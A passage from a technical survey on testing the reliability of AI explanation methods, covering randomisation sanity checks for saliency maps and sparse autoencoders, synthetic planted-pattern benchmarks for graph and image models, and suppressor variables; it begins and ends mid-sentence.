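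The weight test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down until the whole network was random. Another version randomised one layer at a time. The experiments used a large network trained on ImageNet and smaller ones trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (clothing). Heatmaps were compared by rank correlation, with and without the signs of the attributions, and by two measures of image similarity.

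The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests because their heatmaps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero whenever the calculation passes back through a ReLU, which gives sharper pictures. It failed because its heatmaps stayed almost the same however many layers were random, and they still covered most of the digit when the labels were shuffled. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM heatmap, also failed.

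A random network with one hidden layer shows how guided backpropagation can be insensitive to the weights. The network's output is Σ vₖ ReLU(wₖ·x). Its gradient is the sum of vₖwₖ over the active hidden units, and these terms largely cancel because vₖ is negative as often as positive. Guided backpropagation drops the terms with a negative vₖ, leaving a sum of positive multiples of wₖ. A unit is active only when wₖ·x is positive, so each wₖ in the sum points partly towards x. Over many units the other directions average out and the sum points towards x, so the explanation reproduces the input. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical study that reached a similar conclusion about deeper networks.

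Integrated Gradients and gradient × input still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomised, and the rank correlation of their unsigned attributions with the original ones stayed high. But the correlation of the signed attributions fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply by the input or something close to it, so a black background gets zero whatever the weights are. For example, if a fifth of the pixels are ink with value 1 and the rest are 0, multiplying the image by two unrelated sets of gradients drawn from a normal distribution gives two maps with a Pearson correlation of 0 when signs are kept and about 0.58 when they are dropped.

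*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports that Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied that the method passes if the tester keeps the signs of the attribution values. That is a fair defence of the values, but it doesn't help someone who looks only at which pixels are bright, because the picture from a network trained on shuffled labels could pass for a real explanation.

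Adebayo and colleagues make the same point with an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes of brightness without using a model. Its output looks much like several popular heatmaps, and its edges often fall on the object that a person would expect the network to use. Part of the resemblance comes from the network's architecture. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter across the whole image. The pattern of active units stays the same across an even region and changes at an edge, so edges stand out in the gradient even when the filter is random.

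### When a random network uses the same features

The label and weight tests assume that d(U,U₀) is large. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that this assumption fails on the data Adebayo and colleagues used. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A trained network's output depends mainly on that digit, and a random network's output may too, so a correct explainer could highlight the digit in both cases. ImageNet photographs raise the same problem because they usually show one centred object.

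They describe this as confounding. The task determines which images the tester uses and also what the trained model learns, so a comparison on one task mixes the effect of the model with the effect of the images. To remove the confounding, they average over the tasks t that an image x could belong to:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(t | x),

where S is the heatmap, Mₜ a model trained on task t, and M′ the random model. Adebayo and colleagues' test is the special case with only ordinary tasks in the sum.

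Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks that force a trained network to rely on an unusual part of the image. They deleted the bottom half of half the MNIST digits and trained a network to distinguish whole digits from cut ones. On a whole digit, guided backpropagation gave clearly different heatmaps for this network and for a random one. In another task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to classify the shape and a second to classify the digit. Both networks reached 99% accuracy, and guided backpropagation highlighted the shape for the first and the digit for the second. They also placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. After training, the heatmap was positive only on the espresso, while for a random network it covered both pictures.

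These results refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model, but they are weaker evidence that it is a good explainer. Yona and Greenfeld judge the heatmaps by eye from a few examples, a practice that Adebayo and colleagues had warned against. A method can also respond to the model on specially built tasks and still produce nearly the same heatmap for all the ordinary classifiers a developer would use it on. Yona and Greenfeld conclude only that the test may be too weak to choose between methods, since the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both pass the modified version.

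Binder and colleagues found further reasons why U and U₀ may overlap, which come from how the randomising works. Randomising from the top layer down leaves the lower layers intact. The network is then g(φ(x)), where φ is the intact part and g the random part. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, the output can't depend on that pixel whatever weights g has, so a correct explanation must give it a score of zero both before and after randomising. When they randomised everything above layer 12 of an image network, the surface of a lake and a stretch of grass stayed irrelevant.

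Some networks also contain skip connections, which copy activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes remained correlated with the original scores. Because the randomised network still computed much of what it had before, a correct explanation should also keep much of its original content.

Large activations also tend to dominate the output under random weights. Suppose a neuron has two groups of inputs, equal in number, with every value in one group ten times every value in the other, and its weights come from a normal distribution centred on zero. When the total contribution of the larger values is positive, the total from the smaller values exceeds it with probability ½ − arctan(10)/π, or about 3%. Regions that were very active before randomisation therefore usually remain important afterwards.

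These arguments explain why an accurate heatmap might change little when only the top layers are random. By the end of Adebayo and colleagues' procedure, every layer is random, and guided backpropagation's heatmaps have still hardly changed. The arguments about intact layers and about skipping a single layer don't apply there. The argument about large values does, because bright pixels are large inputs, but it predicts only some similarity between the heatmaps, less than guided backpropagation showed.

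### Noise gets the best score

A heatmap of random noise passes the weight test easily, since two noisy maps have nothing in common. Binder and colleagues proved this for the structural similarity index (SSIM), one of the measures that Adebayo and colleagues used. For matching patches of two heatmaps A and B,

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)],

where μ is a patch's mean, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Suppose the means are equal, both variances are 0.04 and C₂ is 0.0009. If a heatmap correctly keeps half its structure when the top layers become random, so that the correlation is 0.5, SSIM is 0.51. If the explainer returns noise, the covariance is zero and SSIM is 0.01. The test counts low similarity as success, so it ranks the noise first.

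The same effect may have helped the plain gradient. In deep ReLU networks, gradients vary from pixel to pixel much as noise does, so a big change in the heatmap may partly reflect this variation rather than sensitivity to what the network learned. Rerunning the explainer would not reveal this, because the gradient produces the same map on every run.

Binder and colleagues first became suspicious when two tests conflicted. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did badly on the test that randomises the model's weights. But when the highest-ranked patches of 1,000 ImageNet photographs were replaced with blurred copies, both methods turned out to have found patches that mattered more than those picked by the gradient, gradient × input or Integrated Gradients. This held for three kinds of network. The conflict by itself doesn't show which test is wrong, because blurring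 has its own evaluator errors, as Binder and colleagues admit, and several of them helped to invent LRP. The proof about noise doesn't depend on either point. Binder and colleagues recommend using the weight test only to check whether randomising changes an explanation at all, and never to rank the explainers that pass.

### Written explanations of a random language model

Null models raise a different problem for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because researchers usually use them to test the score. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained one SAE on a small one-layer language model and another on a copy in which they had shuffled the entries of every weight matrix. Many features from the shuffled model responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". The rest responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of contexts such as computer code, and the researchers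 could not find a sensible interpretation for them. They concluded that training adds structure beyond what the text already contains.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, extended this check to deeper models and to automated scores. They used the Pythia family of language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on five versions of each:

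- the ordinary trained model;
- the model at the start of its training, before it had learned anything;
- a model with every weight matrix redrawn at random, keeping each matrix's original mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept (the lists of numbers that represent each token as it enters the model);
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random numbers in place of an embedding each time a token appeared.

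They sampled 100 features from each SAE and followed Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write and score the descriptions. In their main version, the scorer judged whether the feature was active on marked tokens, and the score was the AUC of these judgements.

For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was close to guessing. The SAEs for the two versions also often rebuilt the activations about equally well. Training the SAEs on ten times as much text didn't change these results for the two model sizes tested. A much smaller SAE for Pythia-1B, with two features per activation dimension and four active at a time, rebuilt the activations much worse but got about the same interpretability score.

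The control's low score shows that the metric responds to a regularity that a random network keeps and the control destroys. In a random network, the word "small" still produces similar activations wherever it occurs, so an SAE can find a feature for it, and "active on the word small" is a correct description. The SAE and the description can thus be right about the random network, with no explainer error. Taking a high score as evidence of a learned mechanism would be a mistake, because the score would then be used to support a claim about the wrong target (a target mismatch).

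Heap and colleagues looked for a measure that would separate the models. For each feature they took the share pₜ of its total activation that fell on token t in its strongest examples, and computed the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ.

A feature that responds only to "small" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose from the early layers to the late ones in the trained model, but in the random models it was generally lower and did not rise like this. The random models' features that were spread over many tokens usually had poor descriptions. Only the trained model had features that were both spread over many tokens and well described. The average score does not show this difference, because a feature for a single word can score as high as a feature for an abstract idea.

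Heap and colleagues say that entropy is only a rough proxy for abstractness. The control had the highest entropy even though its features were meaningless. Descriptions can also fail on simple features. In one random model, a feature responded to the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov", but the explainer described it as responding to nouns and adjectives in various contexts.

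SAE researchers mostly accepted the data but disputed the implication. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter points out that single-token features are the easiest to describe and that random models still have them. Another would bet that random models' features are of much lower quality. The entropy results from Heap and colleagues support both comments. Heap and colleagues also changed their paper's title between versions, from a claim that SAEs can interpret random transformers to a claim about the metrics, and in the revised text they deny that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models.

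A random network may also be a poor null model for language, because it can pass on structure that the text already has. Suppose the activations entering a layer are x = Dz + ε, where z is a long list of features that are mostly zero, D turns them into a shorter list of numbers, and ε is noise. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε,

which has the same form with the same sparse z. An SAE could recover z from Wx as well as from x. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found that random networks with a ReLU may even make their inputs look sparser, but they leave open which effect explains the Pythia results.

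The overlap was smaller for the smallest Pythia models, where random models scored relatively low, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. This agrees with Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, where trained and random versions were easy to tell apart. Other researchers found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because a rare word often corresponds to a meaningful concept, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare.

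### SAEs with random parts

A tester can randomise the explainer instead of the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary SAEs with three versions in which some weights stay at or near their random starting values. All were trained on the same activations from the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The frozen decoder has a fixed random direction for each feature. The frozen encoder has fixed random weights for detecting each feature, so training can change only the thresholds and the decoder. In the soft-frozen decoder, training can change the directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

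If high scores on the usual metrics required learned features, they argue, the ordinary SAEs should score much higher than the handicapped versions. The best handicapped version came close on each metric, scoring 0.87 against the ordinary SAEs' 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Probing picks the single feature most closely related to a concept, such as the language of a text, and measures how well that feature predicts the concept. Causal editing swaps feature values between two subjects, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French.

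However, these scores came from different versions. The averages below are over three training runs of one common SAE design on a middle layer of Gemma.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No handicapped version matches the trained SAE on every metric. The frozen decoder comes close on probing but falls well behind on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. Taking the best of several versions for each metric is a fair way to test whether a high score on that metric alone proves that an SAE has learned features, but it doesn't show that random features do as well overall. Across two models, three layers and two SAE designs, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30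 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With three runs each, the remaining comparisons may have been too noisy to show a difference.

The soft-frozen decoder is the closest match and also the least random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point r can be 0.8r + 0.6u, where u is any direction at right angles to r. Its similarity to u is then 0.6, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any starting direction lies close enough to an arbitrary true feature to reach it is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out full alignment, but substantial partial learning is still possible.

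Their variations suggest that such learning matters for editing. When they raised the required similarity from 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.71 and 0.68. It was 0.56 when the directions were drawn in the same way but kept completely fixed. The probing score hardly depended on the required similarity, staying between 0.64 and 0.67. This supports their explanation for the probing score, that among 73,728 features a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

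Each metric's scores also need to be compared with what a method that does nothing would get. The editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same. An edit that does nothing gets 0 on the first and 1 on the second, so it scores 0.5. On Llama, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance and probed exactly at chance, but still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. The gap is small more because of the metric, or because the trained SAE edits that layer poorly, than because random features are useful. On the Gemma layer in the table, where the trained SAE scores well above 0.5, the frozen decoder loses most of that advantage.

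Korznikov and colleagues repeated the probing with the best five features to address the objection that SAEs might represent concepts with groups of features instead of single ones. The best handicapped version was 3.0% to 7.9% behind the trained SAE, depending on the model, layer and design. The gap was modest but consistent, and in most cases larger than the gap for single features.

They also tested ordinary SAEs on artificial activations with known features. Each activation was a sum of about 20 out of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and some features occurred far more often than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features for each input, recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all among the most frequent. In this experiment, the most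 common 8% of features produce about 55% of all activations, so an SAE can explain much of the variance while missing nearly all the rare features.

Unequal feature frequencies can't fully explain the failure. When every feature was equally common, the three weaker designs still explained about 67% of the variance, and one of them closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK recovered 99.9%. A dictionary of 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions allows so many combinations that the wrong features can rebuild the data fairly well. In an easier simulation with 512 features in 256 dimensions, Heap and colleagues found settings at which a standard SAE recovered almost all the features. The failure therefore depends on the design and on how crowded the features are. TopK's success in simulation didn't carry over to real activations, where its frozen versions also came close to the trained one.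 Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the metrics, not a verdict against SAEs.

### What a match and a difference prove

The two outcomes are not equally informative, and what a match says depends on what the tester randomised.

| What is random | If the result matches the null | If the result differs from the null |
|---|---|---|
| Training labels | The explanation misses what the network learned from the labels, provided the two networks use different features | The explanation reacts to a change in training, but may still be wrong |
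| Model weights, comparing heatmaps | The explanation misses what the weights encode, with the same proviso | The explanation depends on the weights, or is noisy |
| Model weights, comparing SAE scores | The score doesn't show that the model learned the features | The score detects some effect of training |
| Part of the explainer | The score doesn't require that part to be learned | Learning that part helps on this metric |

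None of these tests shows whether a trained model uses the right evidence. If the model relies on a scanner tag, an explainer that correctly reports the tag and one that wrongly reports a rib can both pass, as long as their reports change when the model's weights do. An explainer's output may also change when all the labels are random but not when 5% of them are wrong, and the second case is closer to what a hospital would need to detect.

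Researchers also have to choose how much to randomise. Almost any SAE looks impressive compared with a baseline that uses fresh random numbers for every token. The same SAE may look worthless on an average score when compared with a random network that still passes on each word's identity, even if some of the SAE's features are abstract and correct. A soft-frozen decoder is an even stricter baseline because it has learned part of what the trained SAE has learned. A result is easier to interpret when compared with several null models rather than one. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), an audit of SAE benchmarks, adds a perfect SAE as an upper reference point.

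The null score also has to come from the same metric as the result. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* tests whether SAEs trained with different random seeds learn the same features, and compares every similarity score with the score random dictionaries would get. With limited compute, the SAEs' reconstruction appeared to have stopped improving, but the similarity between their feature directions was within 1.5% of the random level.

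## Does planting a feature in synthetic data give a correct reference?

Randomisation tests can expose an explainer that ignores the model, but an explainer that passes them may still report the wrong features. To grade explanations directly, some researchers generate synthetic data. They plant a pattern in the inputs that determines the label, train a model on the data, and score an explainer by how well it finds the pattern. The program that generates the data records where it puts the pattern, so nobody has to mark the evidence by hand.

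This design is common for graph neural networks, which classify a node by repeatedly combining its numbers with those of its neighbours. Each layer brings in information from nodes one step further away. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues, 2021) describes a much-used dataset called BA-Shapes, a random graph of 300 nodes with 80 "houses" attached, each a square with a triangle on top, and some extra random edges. The network must classify each node as the top, a shoulder or a bottom corner of a house, or as outside all the houses. A good explanation is supposed to highlight the six edges of the node's house.

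Let P be the planted pattern. Since P determined the labels, the reference contains no annotation mistakes. But the score measures d(R,P), the distance between the explanation R and P. This is guaranteed to equal the explainer error, d(R,U), only if U, the pattern the model uses, is exactly P. Researchers usually support this assumption with the model's accuracy, but a model might also give the right labels by using another rule.

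### How a perfect model can miss the pattern

*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) identifies several ways benchmarks with planted features mislead, and *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) summarises them. A network may detect one class's pattern and output the other class by default. Part of a pattern may be enough for a correct prediction. A trivial explainer may find the pattern without describing the network. A poorly trained network may never have learned the pattern, in which case a low score is not evidence against the explainer.

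To see how a default class affects the score, suppose half the graphs contain a house and half contain a five-node cycle. Let h be 1 if the network detects a house and 0 if not, and let its output be 2h − 1, where a positive number means "house". This network classifies every graph correctly but cannot detect a cycle. Its output of −1 on a cycle graph comes entirely from the constant term, so deleting the cycle would not change it.

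Suppose an explainer correctly marks the nodes whose deletion would lower the model's output. It marks five nodes on a house graph and none on a cycle graph, so its mismatch with the planted reference is 0 on the house graph and 5 on the cycle graph. An explainer that always marks the attached shape has a mismatch of 0 on both, although it is wrong about all five nodes of every cycle.

The cycle arguably does matter. A house is a five-node cycle with one extra edge across it, so adding that edge would change the output to "house". Whether the cycle belongs in U depends on whether the explanation covers additions as well as deletions. The planted reference doesn't specify this, so some of the mismatch may be target mismatch.

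Trained networks do learn such defaults. *DT+GNN* (2022) introduces a graph network built from readable decision trees. On a dataset of houses and cycles, the network learned to recognize only houses and treated cycles as "not houses". *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes this as a general tendency of neural networks and concludes that high accuracy doesn't necessarily mean a network has learned the intended concept.

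Trivial explainers do well on BA-Shapes because any two nodes in a house are at most two steps apart. Marking everything within two steps of the node being explained therefore always includes the whole house, whatever the network computed. Chaszczewicz cites a comparison in which simple baselines such as PageRank, which ranks nodes by how often a random walk visits them, almost always beat specialised explainers on the early synthetic datasets.

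### When part of the house is enough

Himmelhuber and colleagues trained a three-layer network on BA-Shapes and tested it on fragments of the graph. It classified left shoulder nodes correctly in nearly all cases, whether the input was the whole house, the square alone or the triangle alone. They also measured the entropy of the predictions, which is lower when the predictions are more certain. For shoulder nodes, the average entropy was 0.96 with the house, slightly higher than the 0.93 with everything within the network's reach. Four equally likely classes would have an entropy of 1.39 in natural units or 2 in bits, so the predictions were far from certain even with the house as input.

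The experiment shows that the square and the triangle are each sufficient, but not that the network ignores the rest of the house. Like the earlier model that outputs 1 if either x₁ or x₂ is 1, the network may respond to both shapes. The fragments are also unlike the graphs it was trained on.

As a remedy, Himmelhuber and colleagues propose testing many fragments and using the one with the lowest entropy and best accuracy as the reference. Tying the reference to a particular network is an improvement, but GNNExplainer, the method they study most closely, also searches for a subgraph that makes the prediction as certain as possible. The new reference would therefore favour GNNExplainer, just as a deletion test favours explainers based on deletion.

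Their results for GNNExplainer also show that the choice of metric can hide a bad explanation. For top nodes, its AUC for separating house edges from other edges was 0.98. But when they kept only its six highest-ranked edges, the network's prediction changed for 66% of these nodes. AUC can be high despite many wrong edges near the top of the ranking because so few edges belong to the house. If an explainer ranks 12 wrong edges above the six right ones and another 588 below them, its AUC is 1 − 12/600 = 0.98, although two-thirds of its top 18 edges are wrong. The area under the precision-recall curve, which Himmelhuber and colleagues recommend instead, was 0.69 for top nodes and 0.51 for shoulders.

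### A second rule that fits every label

A network can also reach perfect accuracy with a rule the designers never thought of. In *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks* (2024), Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda trained three types of network on four synthetic datasets, and all the networks classified every graph correctly. In three of the datasets, the average number of edges per node (the average degree) is enough to separate the classes. In BA2Motif, which contrasts houses with five-node cycles, the average degree is 2 for every cycle graph and 2.08 for every house graph, because each graph has 25 nodes and a house has one more edge than a cycle.

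Fontanesi and colleagues then built a second reference for the degree rule by marking the nodes with more than three neighbours. They scored the same explanations against both references. The table gives the AUCs for CAM, an explainer that splits the output into contributions from each node. GESN, GIN and GC are the three types of network.

| Dataset | Network | Planted pattern | Degree rule |
|---|---|---|---|
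| BA2grid | GESN | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| | GIN | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| | GC | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| BA2Motif | GESN | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| | GIN | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| | GC | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| GridHouse | GESN | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| | GIN | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| | GC | 0.95 | 0.90 |

With only the planted reference, CAM's low scores on GESN would have looked like explainer error, although CAM matches the degree rule perfectly. Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that GESN learned the degree rule while GIN and GC learned the planted one. The evidence for GESN is convincing, but GC on BA2Motif also fits the degree rule better, and the Integrated Gradients score for GIN on BA2grid rises from 0.86 to 1.00 under that rule. Fontanesi and colleagues attribute the Integrated Gradients result to how gradients behave when the nodes carry no information of their own. That may be right, but the argument uses explainers to find out what the networks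 learned when the reliability of explainers is in question. Counting edges is enough to show that the degree rule exists, without any explainer.

One response is to accept several references. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, score an explanation by its intersection over union with the reference it matches best. In a dataset of molecules that cause mutations, for example, carbon rings with either an NH₂ or an NO₂ group count as valid evidence. If a model uses only one of the groups, a correct explanation is not penalised for leaving out the other. But if a molecule has both and the model uses NO₂, an explainer that reports NH₂ still gets a perfect score. The method also covers only the rules that researchers have thought of, and they probably would not have included average degree.

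### Planted shapes in images

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, brought the planted-pattern design to images. They generated 40,000 small greyscale images for each task, using a T-shaped and an L-shaped block figure. One task is linear and three are not:

- In the linear task, an image has either a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right, added to a noisy background.
- In the multiplicative task, the shapes are in the same places but multiply the background instead.
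- In the third, the T or L can appear anywhere and in any of four rotations.
- In the XOR task, every image contains both shapes, each either brighter or darker than the background. The class depends on whether the two have the same sign.

The backgrounds were independent noise, smoothed noise or photographs. The researchers trained a simple neural network and a convolutional one on each task, plus a linear model on the linear task, and required at least 80% accuracy. They compared 16 explainers with four baselines that don't use the model: random numbers, the image itself and two edge detectors.

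No explainer was best throughout, and many often failed to do significantly better than the baselines. With smoothed backgrounds, an edge detector beat nearly every explainer on the XOR task and on the task with moving shapes. Clark, Wilming and Haufe had raised the contrast of the moving shapes until the networks could learn the task, and they warn that this made the shapes stand out strongly. The edge detector's success on that task shows that the planted pattern was easy to find without a model, which is another instance of the trivial-explainer problem.

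They also acknowledge that a model might use only some of the planted pixels. One of their metrics, mass accuracy with the planted pixels as the mask, allows for this by not penalising omissions, but it still counts any attribution outside the shapes as a mistake. That may be unfair with smoothed backgrounds, where most explainers scored worse, because the background pixels are useful to a good model.

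### Features that cancel noise

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a simple example of such a reason. Let s be the signal that determines the label and d an unrelated disturbance, and let the two features be

x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d.

For instance, x₁ might be the brightness of an object, x₂ the brightness of the wall behind it, and d the lighting. On its own, x₂ contains no information about the label. But x₁ − x₂ is exactly the signal s, so the best linear model has weights of 1 and −1. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable. Suppose s is 1 or −1 depending on the class, and d is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. A classifier that uses only the sign of x₁ is then right 69% of the time, while one that uses x₁ − x₂ is always right.

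If s = 1 and d = 3, the input is (4, 3) and the output is 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients assigns 4 to the first feature and −3 to the second. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analysed a similar two-feature problem mathematically and found that most of the explainers it studied give the suppressor some importance. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found the same in simulations for SHAP, LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation, among others.

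Whether these attributions are wrong depends on what the explanation is for. If it is meant to show what the model relied on, a non-zero attribution to x₂ is correct, because lowering x₂ from 3 to 0 while x₁ stayed at 4 would raise the output from 1 to 4. But the attribution would mislead a scientist looking for signs of a disease, because x₂ has no connection with the label. Clark, Wilming and Haufe have the second purpose in mind, and require an important feature to be associated with the label, either statistically or by construction.

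Their own XOR task shows why that last phrase is needed. Each shape is bright half the time and dark half the time in both classes, so a pixel in the T by itself gives no information about the label. It is informative only together with the L, just as x₂ is informative only together with x₁. A test of each feature's own association with the label would therefore exclude both the planted shapes and the suppressors. The two cases differ in how the data arose, but a model trained on the data has no access to that difference.

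The accuracy figures in *XAI-TRIS* suggest that the models did use the background in this way. On the linear task, the linear model's accuracy rose from 89.7% with independent noise to 100% with smoothed noise, even though the shapes were fainter. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels alike, so a model can estimate the noise on top of a shape from the pixels around it and subtract it. If the models did this, some of the explainers' lower scores on smoothed backgrounds are due to target mismatch rather than explainer error.

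The distinction also matters in audits, where a high attribution to a protected attribute cannot by itself show whether the model is discriminating or correcting for a bias in its other inputs. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) goes further and argues that such a model doesn't necessarily "use" the attribute for prediction, since it may only be removing the attribute's influence from other features. But a model that does this still uses the attribute, because two people who differ only in that attribute would get different outputs. In the lighting example, changing x₂ alone changes the output, while changing the lighting moves both features equally and leaves the output at s. An auditor would need to know which of these two changes matters.

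### Testing whether the model uses the pattern

Some recent benchmarks still take the reference from the labelling formula. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) trains networks on 20 features, of which only the first five matter. In its linear task, each of three classes gets a weighted sum of those five features plus some noise, and the highest sum determines the label. The reference for a feature is its share of the sum for the given class. The networks were 92.1% accurate, but even a perfect network could conflict with this reference. A feature with the same weight in all three sums changes them equally, so it never affects which is highest. The reference still gives that feature importance, although a network could not learn to use it from the labels.

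To turn a reference for the data into one for the model, researchers have to change the pattern and see how the model responds. Simply removing it may not be enough. Deleting the extra edge of a house in BA2Motif turns the house into a cycle, but it also lowers the average degree to 2, so a network would change its answer under either rule. A better test uses graphs on which the possible rules disagree:

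| Test graph | Network detects both shapes | Network detects only houses | Network uses average degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | house | house | house |
| Cycle | cycle | cycle | cycle |
| Cycle, plus an edge elsewhere | cycle | cycle | house |
| Cycle with one edge cut | no clear evidence | cycle | cycle |

The first two rows are the ordinary test data, on which all three networks are perfect. The third row exposes the degree rule, and the fourth exposes the default class. Neither edit is entirely natural, since an added edge can create a new loop in a part of the graph that had none. Researchers could add such graphs to the training data, labeled by the planted rule. The degree rule would then no longer fit the labels, so the network would be more likely to learn the planted one.

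Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ran a check of this kind on photographs. They put a translucent watermark on 80% of dog pictures and 20% of cat pictures and trained networks to tell the animals apart. These networks had an AUC of 0.92 on new pictures with the same imbalance, but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. Networks trained with the watermark equally common on both animals scored 0.89 on both test sets. The researchers could therefore tell, without using an explainer, that the first networks relied on the watermark as a shortcut.

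All five attribution methods tested gave pixels in the watermarked area about twice the average importance when the mark was present, however the network had been trained. Whether the watermark had been a shortcut or balanced in training explained only 2–3% of the variation in this measure. When the researchers reversed the colour coding so that dark pixels had high values, two of the methods gave the marked area less importance than the same area without the mark. Attribution seemed to depend more on pixel values than on what the networks had learned.

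This is strong evidence that a highlighted watermark doesn't show that a network uses a shortcut, but weaker evidence that the highlighting was wrong. Networks that had never been shown a watermark had an AUC of 0.90 on clean pictures and 0.85 on pictures with the imbalanced watermark, so the unfamiliar mark probably affected their outputs too. The networks trained on balanced data may have used the watermark as a suppressor, subtracting it to detect the animal underneath. Since the researchers had every test picture with and without the mark, the difference between a network's two outputs would measure the mark's effect, and explanations could be graded against it.

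*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* builds its reference from such differences. It extends FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds whose species depends on parts such as the beak and wings. The importance of part j is

gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without part j),

where f is the model's output. The training data include birds with missing parts, so the edited images are not unfamiliar to the model. Because the reference comes from the model's own output, it remains usable when the model is inaccurate, as with one time-series classifier that had an F1 score of only 0.63.

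The framework tested nine explainers on silhouettes of the birds, on time series that trace their outlines, and on tables. On a similarity score where 1 is perfect, the best explainer reached 0.38 for silhouettes and 0.52 for time series. For tables, the plain gradient scored 0.98 and no other method exceeded 0.78. But each table feature has levels from 0 to 100, and the reference is the fall in output when a feature drops by one level, not when it is removed. Steps this small favour the gradient, as in the fidelity tests, so it was almost certain to score highest. Integrated Gradients, which isn't designed to measure the effect of such a small step, scored 0.64.

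As in deletion tests, redundancy can distort the bird version. If the beak alone or the wings alone are enough to identify a species, the reference gives both an importance of zero. Training on birds with missing parts may make this more common, because it favors networks that can do without any single part. Removing parts in pairs as well as one at a time would show where this has happened.

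## What do models with a known decision rule isolate?

*AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives another example of a network that learned only part of a planted pattern. Objects in the centre and at the edge of each image both determined the label. The trained network reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects at the edge, so a correct explanation would have lost points for leaving out the objects in the centre.

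If researchers set the network's weights by hand, they know U, the features the model uses, and can use it as the reference. The measured mismatch is then exactly the explainer error. There is also no label error, because the network isn't trained on labels. Evaluator error and target mismatch can still affect the score.

### Fourteen networks that detect chemical groups

Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, built 14 graph networks by hand, each of which detects a particular group of atoms (a motif) in a molecule. They took the motifs from a published list of 4,860 chemical patterns and left out rings, which standard graph networks cannot reliably detect.

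Atoms are the nodes and bonds are the edges. The input xᵢ for atom i encodes its element and its number of hydrogens as zeros and ones, and eᵢⱼ encodes the type of bond between atoms i and j. The message from i to j is

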